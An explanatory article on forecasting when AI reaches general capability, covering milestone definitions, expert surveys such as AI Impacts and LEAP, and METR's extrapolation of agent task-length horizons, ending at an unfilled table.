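# Forecasting when AI reaches general capability and how soon agents automate jobs

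## What is being forecast and how forecasts are stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. It has no agreed test, and forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the next century. Some forecasters survey researchers, while others extend measured trends or build mathematical models in which AI speeds up its own development. Related forecasts are about when AI agents (systems that take many steps with tools towards a goal) will be able to do an entire occupation, and when employers will let them.

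Some of the spread in forecasts reflects real disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it comes from people forecasting different things under one name. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley, but when they reach the first haze they can't agree on whether they are inside it. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already counted current models as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

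### Three questions about one job

Forecasts of AGI are usually about frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. How soon small, cheap models will have the same capability is a separate question, and so is how long agents will then take to automate occupations.

A bookkeeper at a building firm with forty employees enters invoices, matches payments to bank statements, runs the payroll and closes the books each month. Suppose that in 2028 (the dates are invented) a frontier model in a data centre can do all of this as well as she does. It may still cost more than her salary, and the owner may not like sending the payroll to an outside company. A small model, one that runs on a single consumer graphics card or a less powerful device, might manage the same work in 2029. A lag of about a year is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in August 2025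 that models running on one gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, and that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

A business could still employ a bookkeeper in 2034. The owner may want a person to be accountable for the tax return, half the receipts may be on paper, and nobody may have had the month needed to rebuild the process around an agent.

Agents might take over bookkeeping years before any model is general, because bookkeeping is one occupation and AGI covers nearly all cognitive work. If the work turns out to be easy, a small model could be enough even then. A firm could also rent a frontier model to do the work before small models are capable of it. A date for AGI therefore implies very little about when bookkeeping will be automated without further arguments about cost and how firms behave.

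### The milestones, from weakest to strongest

Because the term "AGI" is so loosely defined, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly uses narrower milestones. Two other milestones come from surveys of AI researchers.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding at an AI company |
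| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI | AI research |
| AGI | Matches or beats skilled people | Nearly all cognitive work |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | All occupations, physical ones included |
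| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Does every task better and more cheaply than people, without help | All tasks, physical ones included |

Human engineers may still contribute when an AI meets the definition of AC, because the definition only compares two losses. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines AC more exactly. An AI qualifies if today's company, with no human coders and 5% of its computing power given to the AI, would code as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. To qualify as SAR, the AI must also match the research taste of the company's best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

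An AI counts as TED-AI if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once, not all of them, using half of the country's AI computing power.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the most demanding definitions, mainly because they include physical work. A system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer would not qualify if no robot could wire a house. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to leave out work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Because their definition of FAOL depends on feasibility, it could be met while everyone still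 has a job.

Some milestones in this ranking have no clear order. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so HLMI and FAOL may be the same event. SAR and AGI could arrive in either order, since an AI might outperform the best AI researchers but be mediocre at tax law.

Definitions also differ in how much the system may cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI for its expert panel as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that costs three times as much as human labour could meet this definition but would be too expensive to count as HLMI.

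### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to pass from one stated milestone to a much higher one. A takeoff can be short whether it begins in 2028 or 2050.

The usual end point of a takeoff is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who agree on when each milestone arrives can still disagree about whether takeoff is fast, because they measure it between different milestones. Suppose AC arrives in January 2029, SAR in January 2030, TED-AI in July 2030 and ASI in January 2032. Someone who counts from SAR to TED-AI sees a takeoff of six months and will call it fast, while someone who counts from AC to ASI sees one of three years and may well call it slow.

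"Fast takeoff" has no definite meaning unless the speaker says where the takeoff starts and ends. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to ASI would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Those odds aren't comparable to odds for the shorter step from AC to TED-AI, which his co-author Brendan Halstead discussed in the group's August 2026 update.

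### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the possible arrival dates, including "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The 10th percentile is the date by which it has a 10% chance of having arrived, and the 90th percentile is the date by which that chance is 90%. The range between those two dates is the 80% interval, and the forecaster expects the outcome to fall outside it one time in five.

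The mode is the single most likely year, and people often confuse it with the median. Ord's example is the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave for TED-AI. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median is 2030, which is a poor summary on its own because his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

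The mode comes first because the curve is lopsided. Arrival can't be earlier than today but it can be many decades away, so probability bunches up in the near years and trails off in a long tail, and the tail drags the median later. A lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, makes this exact. If the median wait is $m$ years and $\sigma$ measures the spread, then

$$\text{mode} = m\,e^{-\sigma^2}.$$

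With a median of 10 years and $\sigma = 1$, the mode is 3.7 years away, and the chance of arrival by then is 16%. The 80% interval runs from about 3 to 36 years.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, was set close to their most likely year (the mode), and Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. When the AI Futures Project released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings and reported the difference as a delay. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a default date on the group's website that came from Lifland's settings. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists the articles.

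A forecast can be unconditional, accounting for possible wars, regulation and market crashes, or conditional, applying only if something else is true. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated its dates as conditional on development "going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes, for instance, a government stepping in to slow AI down. Before that the group had been unclear, because its documentation implied an adjustment for such slowdowns while some of the authors explicitly assumed none. Anybody who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates than the group gives, even if they accept all its technical judgements.

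Grace and colleagues' HLMI question has a milder condition, that science continues "without major negative disruption". The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has one that is easy to miss. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 *if* that happens. Multiply the two and the chance of AGI by 2050 is around 40%, not 50%. (The multiplication is rough, as these are medians of two separate answers.)

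### Measures of size and capability

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Small models currently have up to about 40 billion parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. It need not be small, and some are far too large for a home computer.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce a model, and the developer pays for it once. Inference compute is the arithmetic the model does each time it is used, so the building firm's agent needs more of it for every invoice it reads. An employer would weigh the cost of inference compute against a wage. Answers can also improve when the developer lets a model work longer on a hard problem, which uses more inference compute.

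A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models score near 100%, the benchmark can no longer measure further progress.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods. The Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* newsletter gives the formula:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}.$$

If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the arithmetic, a training run that uses it counts as three times as large. But the gain may vary with the scale of training. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at one training scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. Better data can also raise the measured gain, so it doesn't reflect better algorithms alone.

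The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, so that it remains useful when individual benchmarks wear out. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. Where several models have been tested on the same benchmarks, the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on one scale.

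Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary zero point and units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A gap of 8 points, for example, is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. No score corresponds to AGI, and Epoch AI concedes in its *FAQ* that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning the model to the benchmarks.

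The AI Futures Project's model links ECI to effective compute, with every tenfold increase in training compute adding the same number of ECI points. In August 2026, the project put the frontier at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the earliest forecasts. In early 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. For the much narrower AC milestone, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030, and the August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Ord's median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and to double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed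 in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Part of that range comes from forecasting different milestones. But Kokotajlo's TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's AGI are fairly close in meaning, since both refer to expert-level cognitive work, and Kokotajlo's median is still 2030 while the panel's is 2050.

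## Surveys and expert panels on the date of AGI

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. After a decade of very fast progress, the medians of the main expert groups were still around mid-century, at 2047 among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and 2050 on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026. This agreement means less than it seems to, because the 2047 figure depends heavily on how the question was worded and on calculations that the respondents never saw.

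### From three answers to a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. To keep the survey short, each person saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and 774 forecast when full automation of labor (FAOL) would.

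Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. The other half received fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the chance of HLMI by the end of each.

Three points aren't a curve, and Grace and colleagues needed a curve for each person in order to read off other years and to combine the two halves of the sample. They used the gamma distribution, a long-tailed curve like the lognormal, whose form depends on two numbers, $k$ and $\theta$. For each respondent a program looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

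$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i;\,k,\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the respondent attached to $t_i$ years and $F$ is the probability that the curve gives for the same wait. Take someone who answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, which were the median answers for HLMI. A gamma curve with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 17$ gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those three points, so the fit is good.

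The last step is to average the curves. For every future year $t$, the team took the mean of all $N$ respondents' probabilities,

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%.

This method gave the survey's dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The same curves reach 10% in 2027 and 2037. The HLMI date barely moved between the first two rounds, from 2061 to 2060, then came forward by 13 years in the year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. FAOL came forward by 48 years, from 2164. Yet the same researchers' dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A 13-year jump would be odd if respondents based their HLMI date on when they thought AI would be able to do particular tasks. It looks more like a change of mood about AI as a whole, though the new mood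 may still be right.

The 2047 date reflects expert opinion from autumn 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, still cited it as the latest from a large expert survey. AI Impacts has since announced the results of the 2024 round under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The phrase "sooner than we thought" suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

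### How the wording moves the date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the median answers before any curve fitting. These medians depend heavily on the question asked.

| Question put to respondents in 2023 | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
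| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who filled in years put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who filled in probabilities gave it even odds only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from the first group and 34 from the second. They assigned the two versions at random, so differences between the groups of people are unlikely to explain a factor of two. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, because a question that mentions a date 40 years off can make 40 years seem like a sensible wait. The earlier rounds all showed the effect in the same direction. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team weights them equally, and its 2047 estimate combines two quite different answers.

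The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger and harder to justify. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, FAOL shouldn't come after HLMI, yet respondents put it about 70 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they offer several candidates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This seems too weak to do much of the work, since respondents would have to expect disruptions severe enough to hold AI back for most of a century. The order of the questions is a better candidate. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Somebody who has just spent a minute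 thinking about the hardest job imaginable will probably give a later date than somebody who has been asked about "every task" in the abstract. (The most popular category for that last occupation was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers seem to have found it hardest to picture the automation of work like their own.)

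Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they thought about occupations, or have answered the FAOL question as though it were about employers adopting the machines. They were supposed to consider only feasibility, but that instruction is easy to forget. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) itself describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, a reading the question rules out. If professional reviewers can make this mistake with the definition in front of them, some of the 774 respondents surely did too.

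So 2116 is a doubtful estimate even of when full automation of labor (FAOL) will be technically feasible. But it would be arbitrary to discard it and keep the 2047 date for HLMI. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has received far more publicity than the FAOL date, although the survey team gave the two equal prominence.

### What the fitting and averaging do

Adamczewski reran the 2023 data with different choices at each step. He objects to the gamma curve because its two adjustable numbers can't generally match three points. The squared-error rule makes this problem worse because it treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%, though near 99% it is a much bigger change in belief. When the curve can't match all three points, it tends to fit two closely and the third poorly. In one bad case, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted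 curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski substituted a flexible curve that passes through every point. He is confident that this is an improvement, but it hardly changes the combined result.

The method of averaging matters far more. If five respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 80% and 95%, the mean is 37% and the median is 5%. In the real data, a minority who expect HLMI soon raise the mean in the early years, and a minority of doubters lower it in the late ones. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so it looks more confident than the mean.

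Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few respondents entered extremely large numbers. These raise the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to 784,000 years.

A subtler problem is that the mean of probabilities almost ignores the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely. If two people say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't apply this directly, because so many fitted curves are practically 0 or 1 in any given year that they outweigh all the others. When he capped the extreme answers first, he had to cap them at odds of roughly one to ten before the result resembled the published mean. The published method therefore behaves roughly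 as if no probability below 10% or above 90% could be trusted, even though half of the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

His own preferred analysis takes medians and merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast of full automation.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
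| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 2073 date is an alternative to 2047 rather than a correction of it, because Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here and only moderate confidence in merging the questions. Merging makes sense if the gap between HLMI and FAOL is purely an effect of wording, like the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities. But if many respondents were dating adoption when they answered about occupations, the merged curve mixes forecasts of two different things. The reanalysis does show that reasonable people can analyze the same answers and get dates 26 years apart.

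He is most confident that the results should show how far apart the respondents are, a change that would not move any forecast date. In his merged analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL in 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so few respondents gave an answer close to the average of about 50%.

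The researchers don't seem to realise this. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said not much and 10% said a lot.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly so that it can distinguish a change of mind from a change in who replied. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others, run alongside surveys of the general public. The panel (LEAP) also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who made accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

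LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the AGI question whose definition and 2050 median appear above. The definition compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI helps people get better at their jobs. If the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

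Multiplying by the 80%, as before, gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' unconditional forecast therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. This date is a rougher estimate than the headline 2050, but it is the right one to compare with other unconditional forecasts.

The same experts expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. For the end of 2026, both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at just over three hours before the survey closed. The panel evidently expects progress from day-long software tasks to expert performance in every desk job to take around twenty years. Forecasters with much earlier dates may agree with the panel's 2030 forecast but expect the later progress to take much less time.

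LEAP's experts have begun to raise their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where 8 is "the technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest and concern impact rather than dates. Wave 9, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about the chances of AI-driven catastrophes. The institute planned to follow it with a wave on benefits.

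### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's panellists forecast whether a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting AGI directly. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute needs the panel's judgement to score answers and reward accuracy. Using a group's future judgement to settle a question is an established technique in forecasting research.

The institute's use of this technique in an earlier question drew criticism. In its first survey wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match when the time came. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post of November 2025, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one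 panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of an upheaval so obvious that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but only the second believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

One of the report's authors at first defended the presentation. The institute then corrected it, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

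Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less than that had no lower option. The author replied that the wording "best matching" covers anything slower, and mentioned that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today may mean different things when they choose the same scenario for 2030.

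The vote-share objection doesn't apply to the AGI question in wave 8, because the institute asked directly for the probability of a majority. But the date is still partly a forecast of other people's opinions. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. Disagreement like that among Ord's hikers, who can't agree on whether they are inside the cloud, would cause this kind of delay. The remaining 20% is ambiguous for the same reason, since it covers both worlds in which AGI doesn't arrive this century and worlds in which it arrives but the panel can't agree that it has.

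### Who answers, and what they know

About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. In her October 2025 methodology FAQ, Katja Grace argues that this is normal for such a large and specialised mailing, and notes that a comparable recent survey had a 4% response rate. Her team paid participants, described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and wrote to every author they could find instead of letting the survey circulate among enthusiasts. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the results can't be explained by a small group already worried about AI.

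Most of that defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, where critics suspected bias. The most telling check on the dates compares people by where they studied. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and invitees with such degrees were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply. A representative sample would thus have given a slightly earlier date, probably by a year or less, which is far smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings. Even so, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

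A survey's results can depend more on who is invited than on who replies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this difference, and its meaning is open to interpretation. Lab staff may be better informed, since they see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does, but they also stand to gain money and reputation from fast progress. A survey of conference authors includes the two groups in proportion to how much each publishes.

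The problem is worse in smaller, more specialised samples. Organisers polled 59 people at a February 2026 gathering for leaders in AI safety, but these leaders were not necessarily representative of the field. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that whole schools of thought were poorly represented, including the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group Pause AI.

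Expertise in machine learning helps answer some parts of the question of when AGI will arrive. A researcher who trains models knows which failures more data is fixing and which have resisted every fix so far. But the date also depends on how much investors will spend, how fast chip factories can grow and whether AI speeds up its own development, and publishing at a machine-learning conference does not qualify someone to forecast any of these. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill. Even within machine learning, the respondents' record is mixed. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, but it has already done so.

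Superforecasters on LEAP give dates within three years of the experts' dates, which suggests that a lack of forecasting skill is not the main fault in the expert estimates. Both groups may be right, or both may rely on the same public arguments and the same instinct that enormous changes take decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. The computing-power models can be badly wrong, but a critic can find the assumption responsible, which isn't possible when a survey respondent writes only "20 years".

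## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents can finish

Unlike a survey respondent, a forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to name a measured quantity, a growth rate and a threshold. For AI agents, the quantity is usually the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can finish, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025, and much of the debate about short timelines since then has been about METR's graph of time horizons.

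### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Others are longer, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). Some of the longest take a working day or more. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics card.

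The team timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This leaves out many attempts, since people succeeded in 286 of 558, excluding those on single-step tasks.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. How long the agent takes doesn't matter. For each model, the team fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

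$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the model's overall ability and $\beta$ how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the two horizons that METR reports:

$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad h_{80} = 2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}.$$

The $\ln 4$ appears because an 80% chance is odds of four to one. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a frontier model, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. A model with these numbers succeeds on 80% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

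Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The fitted curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour therefore solves some hour-long tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance on each, and its horizon doesn't help predict which ones it will solve.

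The curve is also poor evidence of how an agent's failure rate changes during a long task. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, so that each agent has a half-life. He changed his mind in 2026 because better-fitting curves seemed to show that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't determine which view is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is here, the curve is compatible with constant, falling and rising rates.

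Zhao also tested two open models on chains of checkable steps. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the *first* steps, which were the same at both lengths. The task was synthetic, but the result is a reason not to treat a month-long project as twenty day-long tasks in a row.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of 13 models from 2019 to 2025 against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53, bringing the total to 228. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the revised suite.

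| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals. In both columns, the trend is faster the later it starts, so the new tasks explain only part of the acceleration. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the revised suite is better overall.

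The data are weakest for the longest tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14. The other lengths are estimates. Across the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

A horizon is also hard to estimate precisely when a model fails too few tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months later and had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about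 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

METR stopped adding models to that version of the graph after Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026. METR published the replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This doubling time falls between those of the two later trends in version 1.1.

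The doubling time seems fairly reliable, even though the horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR's fastest people worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should, and recent progress has been even faster than the graph implies.

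Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the graph are equal steps in capability. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI and found that it hardly rises with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation between length and difficulty is close to a straight line. They see no reason why it should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which went up to about 30 hours, but every extrapolation to months or years depends on it staying straight.

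### Turning the trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling every $D$ months, then

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right).$$

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos in May 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work-month in just under 21 months, in early 2028. A more demanding case sets the threshold at three work-years (6,000 hours) and assumes that growth slows to the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Reaching that threshold would take 10.9 doublings, or a little over 76 months, which puts the date in late 2032.

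The extrapolation can also start from the more recent November results. If the work week is a 50% horizon (METR's usual headline measure) of 40 hours, the same one-fifth rule gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. At the fast pace, the 80% horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours in May to nearly 10 hours by November, so the two starting points agree fairly well.

| Required 80% horizon | From 3.1 hours (May 2026), doubling every 3.6 months | Same start, every 7 months | From 8 hours (November 2026), every 3.6 months | Same start, every 7 months |
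|---|---|---|---|---|
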